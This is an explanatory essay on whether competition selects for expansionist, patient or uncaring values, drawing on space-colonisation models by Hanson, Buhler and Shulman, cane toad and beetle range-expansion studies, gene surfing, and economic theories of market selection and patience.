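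### Concern for suffering as a penalty

Buhler uses one of these failures to predict which values will be lost. *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference* (2023) describes a hypothetical contest for space between Denmark and France. France wants to occupy as much territory as possible, and Denmark wants to maximise the good it creates minus the bad it causes. The Danes have to divide their efforts between expanding and making sure their expansion does no harm, while the French can put everything into ships and weapons.

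A later essay in the same series applies this to suffering. Buhler compares two kinds of agents that want pleasure: those with humane values, who also oppose suffering, and "positive utilitarians", who are indifferent to it. If the humane agents colonised space as fast as possible, they would expect to cause some suffering for each unit of value they created. Buhler calls this ratio of suffering to value their disvalue penalty. The positive utilitarians' penalty is zero, so the risk of causing suffering gives them no reason to expand more carefully. Buhler concludes that, all else equal, the most expansionist civilisations will care relatively little about suffering, and calls this the upside-focused colonist curse.

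Buhler doubts that humane agents could leave enough of their efforts to prevent suffering until after they had colonised space. Wars with other civilisations would happen during the expansion, and so would any suffering in the minds that colonists create to do the work. Humane agents would also have more to fear from errors or hackers that corrupted their values, and many people who care about suffering doubt that anyone should colonise space at all. If they instead joined the positive utilitarians to argue for caution from within, Buhler expects that those who slowed the project down would be dropped or converted.

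The disvalue penalty, however, measures how bad the fastest strategy looks to an agent. Selection depends on how much growth the agent gives up to avoid that strategy, and the two can be very different. If humane agents could prevent most of the suffering by giving up one-thousandth of their return, they would grow at 4.995 per cent instead of 5. Their share would take about 92,000 years to fall from half to 1 per cent, a hundred times as long as in the earlier example. Buhler does not estimate this loss and is deeply uncertain how strong the effect is.

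The speed of light could reduce the difference further, because if even mildly expansionist civilisations can travel close to that limit, stronger motivation will not get a civilisation to its destination much sooner. Buhler accepted the force of this argument and discussed it with Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who writes on reducing suffering. The argument applies mainly to competition between civilisations already on their way, and less to humane agents whose scruples delay their departure.

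Other objections concern where selection acts. A comment on *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference* argues that Hanson's model puts pressure on colonists at the frontier, but in the very long run most people will live in the interior. They may descend from fast expanders, but they no longer face the same pressure, and conditions there may favour long-term survival and efficient use of materials. The comment adds that a civilisation cannot put its whole surplus into both expansion and internal competition. If values hardly change during the expansion, the settlers will be about as expansionist as the keenest of the first colonists.

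Concern for others might even bring an advantage. Dai suggested that a civilisation may need to be good at philosophy to become truly powerful, since philosophy helped produce logic and science, and that the same ability might lead it to moral truths. The physicist David Deutsch argues that lasting growth in knowledge requires tolerance, openness to criticism and respect for truth. A society with these habits might correct its moral errors as well as its scientific ones. Buhler was moved by Dai's suggestion but replied that it would require the orthogonality thesis to be almost completely false. That thesis holds that an agent can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any ultimate aim. Buhler's reply seems right about moral truth, because an agent can use science without adopting its discoverers' morals. Deutsch's argument assumes less, since it could succeed if tolerant societies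 simply learned faster than intolerant ones.

### Races nobody wants and races somebody wants

Carlsmith distinguishes these conflicts of value from negative-sum races, which leave every participant worse off than some available alternative. In an arms race, for example, each side might prefer that both had smaller arsenals but keep building because the other does.

A simple model shows how the two differ. Two powers each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns part of what it owns in the attempt, and wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what it burns. If they burn a and b, the first power ends up with

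(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b)

When both want to own as much as possible, each can do no better than burn 0.25 if the other does the same. Each then wins half of the second galaxy and finishes with 0.75, compared with 1 if they had agreed to divide it peacefully. The race wastes a quarter of all the resources, but it doesn't select between their values because their shares remain equal.

Suppose the second power is close to a locust and cares only about how much of the new galaxy it wins, so it burns its entire half. The first power's best response is to burn about 0.21, which wins it 29 per cent of the new galaxy and leaves it with 0.59 in total. The locust takes the other 71 per cent, so it would refuse to share equally. It might accept 75 per cent without a fight, which would leave the first power with 0.75 in total. This bargain would reduce the waste but still give the locust most of the new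 territory. Carlsmith's locusts would be harder to bargain with, because they enjoy burning resources.

Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help rivals escape many negative-sum races, for instance by making their commitments more credible. With locusts, he thinks the usual answer is to prevent or constrain the competition, which has its own dangers.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for a process that can begin as a negative-sum race. Companies competing hard to build a technology may cut corners on safety, and Dafoe argues that the same can happen to any human value that conflicts with performance. The decision-makers may still hold the value and regret what they give up, in which case they would all welcome an enforceable agreement. Erosion becomes selection on values if those who never held the value outcompete those who did, or if successors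 grow up without it.

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) names the pressure to sacrifice whatever does not help one compete after an ancient god. Carlsmith objects that the essay does not separate the two problems clearly enough, and Alexander's examples support him. In one, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Every owner profits if all of them filter their waste, but each can save money by switching off the filter. This is a negative-sum race, and a rule binding all the owners would make them all richer. In another, rats on an island spend their spare time making art until the island fills up, and a sect that gives up art to gather more food outbreeds the rest. A rule limiting foraging would also benefit the sect's members if they miss their art, but if they never cared about it, the rule would only hold them back and the artists would have to impose it on them.

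## Races into unclaimed territory

The claim that competition favours expansionist values is strongest at the frontier, because there may be nobody beyond the edge of settled land to enforce a rule against racing. Whoever arrives first takes the resource and can use it to go further, while anyone slower drops out of the leading group. A type that grows slightly more slowly than its rival can keep a large share of a crowded population for thousands of years, but at a moving edge it may soon have no members left there.

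### Oases and seeds

Hanson's 1998 model treats space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed, which could be a small automated spacecraft, lands at an oasis and founds a colony. The colony grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own, most of which fail on the way. The number that reach the next region intact is

G = R / (C × A)

R is the stock of resources the colony has left after building its launching equipment, and it grows the longer the colony stays. C is the amount of resources needed for one more seed, which is higher for faster and tougher seeds, so the colony can launch R / C seeds. A is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the journey, and it rises with distance. If a colony has 1,000 units of resources, each seed takes one unit and one in 100 survives, G is 10.

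Colonists choose how long to stay at each oasis, how far to fly, and how fast and tough to make their seeds. The colonists who stay at the leading edge are those whose choices give the highest average speed, counting stops, provided G is at least 1.

Suppose, for example, that each flight covers 100 light years in 200 years, and that colonies start with one unit of resources and double it every ten years. A patient colony launches after about 100 years with 1,000 units, and ten of its seeds survive. A hasty colony launches after 66 years with 100 units, and one seed survives. The patient line multiplies tenfold with every hop, but each hop takes 300 years instead of 266. After 10,000 years, the hasty line is about 400 light years ahead. Its members that have dropped back from the edge will have had more than a thousand years to fill the territory before the patient line arrives.

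At a stable leading edge, an average of only one seed from each oasis survives to found a new colony. If more than one survived, some colonists could accept more losses in order to spread faster, by leaving earlier or flying further, and their descendants would become the new leading edge. If fewer than one survived, the line would die out.

Winning this race depends on seeds surviving the trip and on when colonies launch them, as well as on speed. If the risk per light year is constant, halving it can reduce the number of seeds a colony must launch from a trillion to a million, so the colony could put up to a million times as many resources into each seed. Leading-edge colonists also wait to launch until growth at their oasis has begun to slow. Hanson infers that even colonists with the preferences this race favours would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here slows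 down.

They also have what he calls infinite patience. Far from its origin, the wave of colonisation settles into a fixed shape that moves at a constant speed, so a seed that lands ten light years behind the front has the same prospects today as in a million years. Colonists therefore don't discount returns merely because they come later. They would give up one seed at the front now for 1.01 there in a million years. But they care very little about returns that fall behind the front. A project that will enrich their home oasis in a thousand years is worth little to them, since by then the front will be hundreds of light years away. Somebody who wanted to live well at home would prefer that project to the extra seeds.

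The model assumes that values vary or can change, that colonies are independent, and that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases. Hanson thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that the wave has passed through enough generations for selection to determine behaviour at the front. The model therefore describes the outcome of selection but not how many generations it takes, and his critics have concentrated on this omission.

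### Those who fall behind

Most settled space will eventually lie far behind the front. In Hanson's 2008 essay, colonists there keep trying to catch up, because an intense race has favoured those who respond to setbacks this way. They give up a reliable middle speed for a chance of going much faster, at the risk of going much slower. Earlier arrivals have taken the best oases, so these colonists settle for poorer ones, stay longer, and send out more seeds that travel more slowly and less far. On average, this leaves them even further behind. If everybody behaved like this, the territory behind the front would contain little but failed seeds, abandoned colonies and resources that nobody could use quickly.

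In his 1998 paper, Hanson compared this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. He suggested that such a wave might already have passed our solar system, which would explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight and matter. He also allowed for a second wave of slower colonists with quite different preferences, who could live on what the first wave left. If they travelled at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, they would have reached less than half its volume, but that could still be an enormous territory for colonists who were not especially keen to expand.

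The 2008 essay adds a more important exception. Colonists can stay competitive at the front for a long time even if they occasionally leave a few settlers at an oasis far behind. These settlers could soon refill the region, and Hanson assumes that the first to develop an oasis can hold it against invaders. The race selects only weakly against leaving settlers behind, so he expects the settlers' way of life to be "somewhat arbitrary".

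This is a large concession, because the race determines who reaches a region first, but what becomes of the region depends on traits that the race has hardly selected for. For example, if the fastest colonists happened to leave behind a few settlers who loved music, the region could fill with musicians. Hanson is also modest about the whole forecast, giving at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

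### The cost of carrying other aims

In a 2012 calculation that Buhler later cited, Carl Shulman estimated how much colonists would slow down by keeping other aims for later. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start sending out self-replicating probes to colonise space at about the same time. The Locusts want only to expand, while the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives.

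Such a probe must carry a vast amount of astronomical and technical information. Shulman reckoned that an instruction to produce welfare once the race is over might increase the storage it needs by only one part in a billion. The instruction could even be simply to obey later orders. Since engines, fuel and machinery would probably weigh far more than the storage, he thought the instruction might slow the probe by only a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind the Locusts, or about four days at close to the speed of light. Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would cause much larger differences.

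The argument depends on this comparison with chance, because if the journey were perfectly predictable, a civilisation that arrived four days late at an empty galaxy would still lose it. The argument can tolerate some error in the figures. A slowdown a thousand times greater would put the Eudaimonians ten light years behind, no more than the distance between the two civilisations' starting points in one of Shulman's examples. A slowdown a million times greater would put them 10,000 light years behind, and luck would rarely make up for that where both were heading for the same galaxies. The estimate also covers only the burden of carrying the instruction, and leaves out any scruples that would affect how the Eudaimonians travel, such as a refusal to burn inhabited systems for fuel.

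Even a speed difference of a trillionth would matter if the territory were endless. After a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, so only those within some billions of light years are reachable. Selection can therefore act only over a limited distance. The limit also reduces waste, because the Eudaimonians would burn resources for speed only while this still won them territory, and so would have no reason to burn the last oases.

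Hanson answered in the comments that people who control a large part of the initial frontier can end up with a large part of the unburned resources. But he said they must first compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for their own purposes only once it is too far behind to matter in the race. He thought this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". One commenter replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Hanson and Shulman agree on much of the mechanism.

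### Long jumps

Hanson's colonists move in short hops. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) instead considered a civilisation that sends a probe straight to every galaxy it can reach. The probes coast most of the way, so reaching a more distant galaxy mainly takes longer. They calculated that solar collectors made from the planet Mercury could gather the energy for the whole launch in about six hours. On arrival, each probe would build copies of itself and send them to the stars of its galaxy, reaching nearly every star within two or three generations of copies.

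Armstrong and Sandberg replied to Hanson that colonists' cultures would have little opportunity to converge on rapid, wasteful expansion in so few generations. The arithmetic supports them. If a value gives its holders an advantage of 0.1 per cent per generation, two generations would take it from 50 per cent of colonists to 50.05 per cent. Ten thousand generations would multiply its odds by about 22,000, enough to take it from half the colonists to practically all of them.

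Selection would still act once, at the launch, since a civilisation has to send probes to claim any territory. But people who don't love expansion could also have reasons to send them. Armstrong and Sandberg mention oppressed groups that want to escape and civilisations that want to survive a disaster at home. A government with no use for the universe might fill it with "police probes" to stop its own dissidents from escaping or to keep rivals from claiming it.

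Whether anyone can make such long jumps depends largely on dust. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, hitting a tiny grain could destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that, for the furthest galaxies, about 31 probes would have to set out for one to arrive. This number rises exponentially with the density of dangerous dust, so if there were ten times as much, their formula would give more than 700 trillion. Hanson's 2008 scenario assumes that no seed can reliably make a fast voyage of a million light years. A forecast about values therefore depends partly on how much dust there is between galaxies.

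### The speed of light as a ceiling

*Space races* gives a formula that shows how much the speed of light narrows the gap between keen and mild expansionists. If a civilisation turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and converts the rest into launch energy with perfect efficiency, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. The table applies this formula to a journey of 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way.

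| Share of resources used as energy | Speed, as a share of the speed of light | Years to travel 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% | 115,470 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 100,504 |
| 99% | 99.995% | 100,005 |

Going from 90 to 99 per cent leaves the civilisation with a tenth as many probes, but it saves about 500 years, and an agent that arrives that much earlier than its rivals wins the star.

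A group's starting position may matter more than how much it wants to win. According to *Space races*, if two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send faster probes to every target and take them all. Eudaimonians who start out richer and are willing to spend their wealth on the race could then beat poorer Locusts. If dust and radiation hold both groups to the same top speed, neither has an advantage, but they might still waste resources by launching huge numbers of probes to improve their chances of winning. Unless they do, the expansion would use very few resources compared with the territory it gained.

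A cautious group can also recover from a late start. Over a billion light years, a speed advantage of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay, so a group that spent a thousand years reflecting would need to be faster by only one part in a million to arrive at the same time as its rivals. But it would need a source of extra speed, such as technology it developed in the meantime, and its rivals might choose to wait for the same technology.

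Gathering resources nearby can also help a group arrive first. In an example from *Space races*, the poorer of two groups would take 361 years to reach a destination 200 light years away, while the richer group would take 240. If the poorer group settles nearby systems first and uses their resources to launch a faster probe, it can arrive in 214 years. The richer group could do the same, so the advantage goes to agents who plan ahead, regardless of their goals.

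A head start could be decisive between civilisations from different planets. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) divides aliens into "loud" ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and "quiet" ones, which don't do all three. In the paper's model, loud aliens, which it calls "grabby", fill the universe early. Any species that finds the universe still looking empty, as humans do, must have appeared before that happened, which would explain why humans arrived so early in cosmic history. Each of the model's three parameters is uncertain by a factor of roughly four.

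In this model, the civilisations that expand get the territory, even if most never expand. But "loud" and "quiet" describe a civilisation's conduct, which is only a rough guide to its values. A civilisation that occupied every galaxy with unobtrusive police probes would count as quiet, and one that visibly rebuilt galaxies to house contented people would count as loud.

### Cane toads in Australia

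Biologists can observe frontiers directly. In 1935, people brought cane toads from Hawaii to north-eastern Australia to control agricultural pests. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) reports that the toads' advance across the tropics has since accelerated from about 15 to 60 kilometres a year. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 radio-tracking studies covering 650 animals. Toads stay fairly close to home in French Guiana, where the species is native, and in Hawaii and eastern Australia. But across tropical Australia, the distance toads cover in a day rose from about 20 metres to 200.

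Shine and colleagues attribute this to two processes, natural selection and spatial sorting. Toads are scarce at the front, so the population there can grow exponentially, and natural selection favours those that reproduce quickly. Spatial sorting occurs because only the toads that travel furthest in each generation reach the front, where they breed with one another and their young start life. Genes for fast travel can therefore accumulate even if they don't increase the number of offspring.

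The change is at least partly genetic. *The accelerating anuran* reports that toads from the front and from long-settled areas move differently even when researchers raise them in captivity under the same conditions. The evidence on leg length is less clear. Hudson, Brown and Shine (2016), in *It is lonely at the front*, measured more than 3,000 wild toads from 67 sites in Hawaii and Australia. Toads with longer hind legs travel further in a day, yet relative leg length first fell as the toads spread west and rose again only near the front. The limb measurements also had low heritability, between 2 and 17 per cent. Toads at the front also differ from those in long-settled areas in how often they breed and how common spinal arthritis is, both of which constant travel might be expected to affect.

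The toads evolved greater speed in only one of the three regions that Shine and colleagues compared outside the species' native range. The southern front in Australia has advanced by less than 10 kilometres a year, and the toads there do not travel unusually far. Shine and colleagues think that cold nights hold them back. In Hawaii, long journeys were risky because water is hard to find in many places, and they brought little benefit because there was little empty habitat to invade. *Evolution of reproductive life‐history and dispersal traits during the range expansion* likewise found only a weak sign of spatial sorting in a beetle introduced for biological control, perhaps because it was poorly adapted to conditions at the edge of its new range.

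### Invasions in the laboratory

A wild invasion happens only once, so it is hard to tell how much evolution contributed to its speed. Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (*Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, 2017) therefore let flour beetles spread through 60 rows of connected boxes. In some rows they shuffled the beetles every generation, keeping the number in each box the same, so that fast beetles could not collect at the edge.

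After eight generations, the beetles in the unshuffled rows had spread 6 per cent faster than those in the shuffled rows. Descendants of those at the unshuffled edge dispersed about 35 per cent more than descendants of shuffled beetles, though the margin of error just includes no difference. Their populations grew 9.9 per cent more slowly. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues found little sign that the best dispersers bred least, so they suspect that harmful genes had built up at the edge by chance.

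Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, did a similar experiment with bean beetles. After ten generations, the populations that were free to evolve had spread 8.9 per cent further on average than the shuffled ones. But their speeds varied about 41 times as much between runs, and they included the two slowest runs in the experiment. The two groups did not differ in how fast the beetles reproduced.

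In both experiments, fast dispersers had a real but small advantage, as one might expect after so few generations, and evolution made the outcome less predictable. Ochocki and Miller contrast this with an experiment on plants that reproduce asexually, in which evolution made the runs more alike. They suggest that without sex to mix the genes, the fastest lineage tends to take over the front each time. Space probes that copied themselves exactly would resemble the plants more than the beetles, so selection on their behaviour might be more dependable than it is among animals, provided the first probes differed enough for one lineage to be faster.

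### Luck at the edge

Chance strongly affects which genes spread at a frontier because only a few individuals found each new settlement. *The Rate of Beneficial Mutations Surfing on the Wave* describes the mechanism. Pioneers at the front multiply because only they have access to empty space, and their offspring can stay close enough to the front to do the same. The pioneers' genes travel forward with them, whether or not those genes are useful, in a process biologists call gene surfing.

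Harmful genes can spread in the same way. *Dissection of the mutation accumulation process during bacterial range expansions* reports experiments where expanding populations of *E. coli* accumulated harmful mutations. There is evidence that expanding bacteria can still evolve to spread faster, so a population can become less healthy while spreading faster. *Allele surfing causes maladaptation in a Pacific salmon of conservation concern* attributes poor adaptation in wild salmon to gene surfing.

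*Serial founder effects slow range expansion in an invasive social insect* reports that the damage slows the spread of the Asian honey bee in Australia. Colonies at the edge of the range descend from a succession of small founding groups and have lost much of their variety at the gene that determines sex. Bees that inherit two identical copies of this gene die, so the colonies produce fewer offspring.

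Chance can also produce results that look like selection. Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir (2018), in *Parallels and promising directions*, discuss bacterial colonies that grow from a single ancestor. Some lineages leave vastly more descendants than others without natural selection, a pattern known as "fictitious selection". They compare this to the powerful men, possibly including Genghis Khan, who have millions of male descendants today. They attribute the distribution of male lineages among humans more to chance, culture and technology than to heritable genetic differences.

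The same could happen to values. If one person in ten holds some view and five people picked at random found a colony, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of them holds it. With fifty founders, the chance is about half a per cent. A few small foundings in a row could therefore make a view universal across a continent, or eliminate it there, even if the view had no effect on how fast anyone travelled. Someone surveying the continent later might easily conclude, mistakenly, that the view had helped its holders to expand.

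### Movement and motives

The animal studies show that fast movers can collect at the edge of an expanding population within decades if movement is heritable and suitable habitat continues ahead of them. Toads spread towards Western Australia without wanting to reach it, but people and machines can move into new territory for many different reasons. A study of how far animals move cannot show which of those reasons would spread.

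According to Shine and colleagues, the toads first stopped returning to the same shelter each day, and only later began to travel further each night. If human settlers are at all similar, attachment to home might be the first value to decline at a frontier. This would favour people who don't mind leaving, whether or not they want to spread, so a group attached to its valley could lose ground to one with no strong feelings about where it lived.

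Hanson faced the same uncertainty about what his colonists pass on, which might be a fixed habit, such as launching seeds a certain time after landing, or a determination to win the race at any cost. Both can produce the same speed on uniform terrain. At the edge of a galaxy, where oases become scarce, the best strategy is to slow down and build up reserves. Colonists with a fixed habit of launching early could lose most of their seeds in the gap. Those determined to win would adapt, but so would Eudaimonians who wanted the galaxies beyond for some other purpose. Uneven terrain therefore favours foresight more clearly than a love of expansion.

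## Which owners markets favour

Where land is already settled and owners can keep what they have, a group increases its share of wealth mainly by investing. Economists have compared this kind of competition to natural selection since the mid-twentieth century. According to their market selection hypothesis, firms and investors who fail to maximise profit lose their capital to those who do.

The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that firms that happen to make a profit survive, whatever their managers were trying to do. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they had picked at random, with petrol stations on only one of them. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving, though none of them knew about the petrol. In 1953 Milton Friedman used a similar argument to defend theories that treat firms as profit-maximisers.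 Managers might follow habit or guesswork, but firms that stray far from the most profitable course tend to run out of money, so the survivors behave roughly as the theory predicts.

### Firms and their owners

Competition that selects among firms does not necessarily select among their owners. Suppose two people hold equal stakes in an airline. One spends the dividends on an orchestra, and the other uses them to buy more shares. The airline flies the same routes and earns the same profit either way, but only the second owner's stake grows.

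An owner's wealth grows at the rate of return minus the fraction of wealth the owner spends. Someone who refuses to dump waste in a river might earn 4 per cent a year while a less scrupulous rival earns 5. If the scrupulous owner spends 1 per cent of wealth a year and the rival spends 3, the scrupulous owner's wealth grows by 3 per cent and the rival's by 2. A modest difference in spending can therefore outweigh the scruple, though the scruple is still a handicap, since an unscrupulous owner who spent only 1 per cent would outgrow them both.

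Who controls the firm also matters. A sole owner can accept a 4 per cent return indefinitely, but a company with outside shareholders may be taken over by a buyer who sees that the factory would earn more if it dumped its waste.

### The most patient household

Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that if some households are more patient than others, the more patient ones will end up with all the capital and the rest will live at subsistence. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) derived a version in which the less patient households live on their wages.

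Economists measure patience by a discount factor. A household with a factor of 0.98 values satisfaction next year at 98 per cent of the same satisfaction now. It keeps its spending constant only if interest makes up for this impatience. That requires 0.98 × (1 + r) = 1, or an interest rate r of about 2.04 per cent. A household with a factor of 0.97 needs about 3.09 per cent.

The patient household keeps saving while the interest rate is above 2.04 per cent. Its extra capital lowers the rate until it reaches 2.04 per cent, because a workshop's tenth lathe adds less to output than its second. At that rate the less patient household prefers to spend more now and less later, so it runs down its savings until it has none.

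This result needs strong assumptions. Households must live forever, or care about their descendants exactly as they care about themselves, and their patience must never change. They must all earn the same return and be unable to borrow against future wages. Becker described a steady state, but later economists found that in some versions of the model the economy need not reach it. Even in that state, the less patient household loses its wealth but can still live on its wages, as long as somebody will pay for its labour.

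The speed is easiest to work out for two owners who live entirely off their wealth and have logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of their spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. Such owners spend a fixed fraction of their wealth every year, equal to one minus the discount factor. The owner with a factor of 0.98 spends 2 per cent, and the owner with 0.97 spends 3 per cent. If both earn interest r on the rest, the first owner's wealth changes by a factor of 0.98 × (1 + r) each year and the second's by 0.97 × (1 + r). The interest rate cancels out of the comparison, so the odds in favour of the patient owner rise by about 1.03 per cent a year. If that owner starts with 1 per cent of the wealth, reaching half takes

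ln 99 / ln(0.98 / 0.97) ≈ 448 years

A family that began in 1578 would be getting there about now.

### Patience and accurate beliefs

Investors also have to predict the future, and a patient owner who keeps backing the wrong companies will not stay rich. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out how patience and accuracy combine. In the simplest case, where the same odds apply every year, each owner has a survival index:

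survival index = ln β − D

Here β is the discount factor and D is a penalty for inaccurate beliefs. D is the average of ln(true probability / believed probability) over all possible outcomes, weighted by the true probabilities. It is zero for someone whose beliefs are correct. The share of anyone whose index is lower than someone else's tends to zero.

Suppose that good and bad harvests are equally likely, and that four owners can bet on them.

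| Owner | Discount factor | Believed chance of a good harvest | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.98 | 50% | −0.020 |
| Second | 0.97 | 50% | −0.030 |
| Third | 0.98 | 55% | −0.025 |
| Fourth | 0.98 | 60% | −0.041 |

The first owner eventually displaces everyone else. If the first were absent, the third would win, because the third's small error does less harm than the second's impatience. The fourth owner is more patient than the second but would still lose to the second because of a larger error. Blume and Easley also compared people who update their beliefs by the laws of probability. The market favours those who start with fewer possibilities to sort through, provided those possibilities include the truth. In a later paper, Blume and Easley showed that such conditions are necessary for survival but do not guarantee it.

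This index determines who survives when markets are complete, meaning that people can trade in advance on every possible outcome. Owners who overestimate the chance of a good harvest will sell their claims to income in bad years too cheaply, and so lose wealth on average to people who know the odds. How much two owners consume after any run of harvests depends on the weight each gave to that run beforehand, which is the probability they assigned to it, discounted for every year of waiting. Over time, the weight that the owner with the lower index gave to the actual run becomes negligible compared with the other owner's. Since total output in the model is limited, the consumption of the owner with the lower index must fall towards zero. Attitudes to risk can affect how quickly this happens, but not who survives.

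In incomplete markets, by contrast, mistaken beliefs can be profitable. Suppose farmers can store grain but cannot buy insurance. A farmer who wrongly expects frequent famines will store more than the odds justify, and may eventually buy the neighbours' land. Blume and Easley showed that survival in such markets can also depend on how much satisfaction people get from different levels of consumption, and that the market selection hypothesis can fail.

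Real markets are incomplete, and this may be partly a good thing. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) argue for restricting some financial trade when people hold different beliefs, because complete markets let people bet their way into poverty. Massari, in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, finds that differences of opinion can also survive market selection if some traders learn from the market consensus.

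### Saving for descendants

In these models, patience is fixed and the market sorts people by it. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, instead asked what attitudes to saving and work natural selection would produce when wealth supports children. In their model, the population grows to the largest size the environment can sustain. A family that saves too little leaves its descendants short of capital, while one that saves too much has fewer children than it could have raised.

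In Hansson and Stuart's model, the families that survive act as if they gave every generation's welfare the same weight as their own. They are more patient than most people, but this patience reflects concern for descendants rather than love of wealth. It is also limited, because they save a particular amount that depends on their surroundings, whereas in Becker's model the most patient household wins however patient it is.

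Collins writes in *Natural selection and saving* that the model implies harsh, thinly populated environments select for hard work and accumulation. Hansson and Stuart suggest that this might be why regions with cold winters were the first to escape subsistence. Collins sees a difficulty with this explanation because those regions later became densely populated, so the preferences would have to date from the first settlers and have changed little since. In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) drew on the same model when he asked whether evolutionary pressure would leave our descendants wanting what we want.

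### Patience and wealth in Denmark

*Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) tested whether patient people are richer. In February 2015, 3,620 Danes born between 1973 and 1983 took part in an online experiment with real money. In the tasks used to measure patience, they divided ten blocks of points between a payment in 8 weeks and a payment in 16 weeks, with a bonus of 5 to 25 per cent on whatever they postponed. Epper and colleagues then compared the share of blocks each person postponed with that person's wealth in administrative records.

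The most patient third ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in wealth than the least patient third, and the gap stayed about the same from 2001 to 2015. Having the highest patience score rather than the lowest was associated with ranking 11.4 percentiles higher, or 8.5 after controlling for 70 variables, including education, income, school grades and parents' wealth. Patience predicted wealth about as well as education did, and about half as well as parents' wealth. Among people with less than a month's income in liquid savings, patience had no clear link to wealth. Epper and colleagues expected this, because people who cannot borrow have little left to spend, however impatient they are.

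The result fits the theory, but patience on its own accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in people's wealth rank. A small effect can compound over centuries if it lasts. The experiment cannot show whether families stay patient for 448 years, because it measured choices over a few weeks by people in early middle age. Only 13 per cent of those invited completed it.

The study also found no clear evidence that markets disadvantage generous people. Those who made the most altruistic choices in the experiment ranked 3.7 percentiles lower in wealth than those who made the least altruistic ones, but the margin of error includes zero. Patience was much more clearly linked to wealth than altruism or willingness to take risks was.

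### What customers choose

A firm's survival depends on demand for its products as well as on its efficiency. Earlier studies had trouble separating the two because they usually measured productivity by revenue, which combines how much a factory makes with the price it can charge. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) used data on American factories between 1977 and 1997 that recorded quantities and prices separately. It covered eleven simple products, including bread, sugar and ready-mixed concrete, chosen so that a tonne from one factory was much like a tonne from another.

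Factories that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less, so their revenue understated their efficiency. Both efficiency and strong demand helped factories survive, but differences in demand mattered more. Even in the concrete industry, a factory with old mixers could outlast a more efficient one if nearby builders preferred to deal with it.

Buyers' values therefore shape what firms do, whatever the owners want. If enough people will pay extra for eggs from hens that live outdoors, farmers who care nothing for hens will let them out. Cruelty that makes eggs cheaper is also profitable when buyers do not mind it or do not know about it. The same applies to any product, including AI systems.

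Buyers influence what is produced in proportion to what they spend, so impatient people have more influence than their wealth suggests. When the two owners in the 448-year example have equal wealth, the impatient one does 60 per cent of the spending, so the patient owner's factories mostly serve the impatient owner's tastes. This influence fades as the impatient owner's wealth shrinks, but it remains large for several centuries.

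### Which aims suit a patient investor

If a miser and a monastery are equally patient and reinvest at the same return, market selection does not favour one over the other. It works against owners whose aims require spending now, such as feeding people who are hungry this year. Someone who cares equally about people in every century might be more patient than the miser, but might also conclude that saving a child today would do more good than having a larger fund later.

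Markets therefore select among values, but not according to whether those values are expansionist or cautious. Cautious investors who want time to reflect before acting can leave their money to grow while they think, whereas enthusiasts for growth will fall behind if they put their money into ventures that lose it.

In a growing economy it also matters how quickly an owner has enough. In the standard savings model that Epper and colleagues use, an owner's spending grows at the rate

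(r − ρ) / θ

where r is the interest rate, ρ is the rate at which the owner discounts the future, and θ measures how fast extra spending loses its appeal. With logarithmic utility, θ is 1. Suppose interest is 5 per cent. An owner with ρ = 2 per cent and θ = 1 increases spending by 3 per cent a year. A more patient owner with ρ = 1 per cent but θ = 2 increases it by only 2 per cent a year. The second owner expects to be rich later and sees little point in going without now. If both live off their investments, the less patient owner eventually holds almost everything.

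Someone who values the thousandth protected forest as much as the first has a θ of zero, and will put off spending for as long as the return exceeds ρ. The growing economy therefore favours aims that can always absorb more resources, which are closer than patience to the usual worry about expansionist values. But such aims can be generous, since wanting to cure as many people as possible is as open-ended as wanting to own as many factories as possible.

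### Heirs, wars and taxes

Four and a half centuries is about fifteen generations. If each has a 10 per cent chance of producing an heir who squanders the fortune, only about 21 per cent of patient families will keep their fortunes through all fifteen. Many bequests are also not part of a plan to build a dynasty. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites research which found that around half of inherited wealth is money left over because people died sooner than they had planned for.

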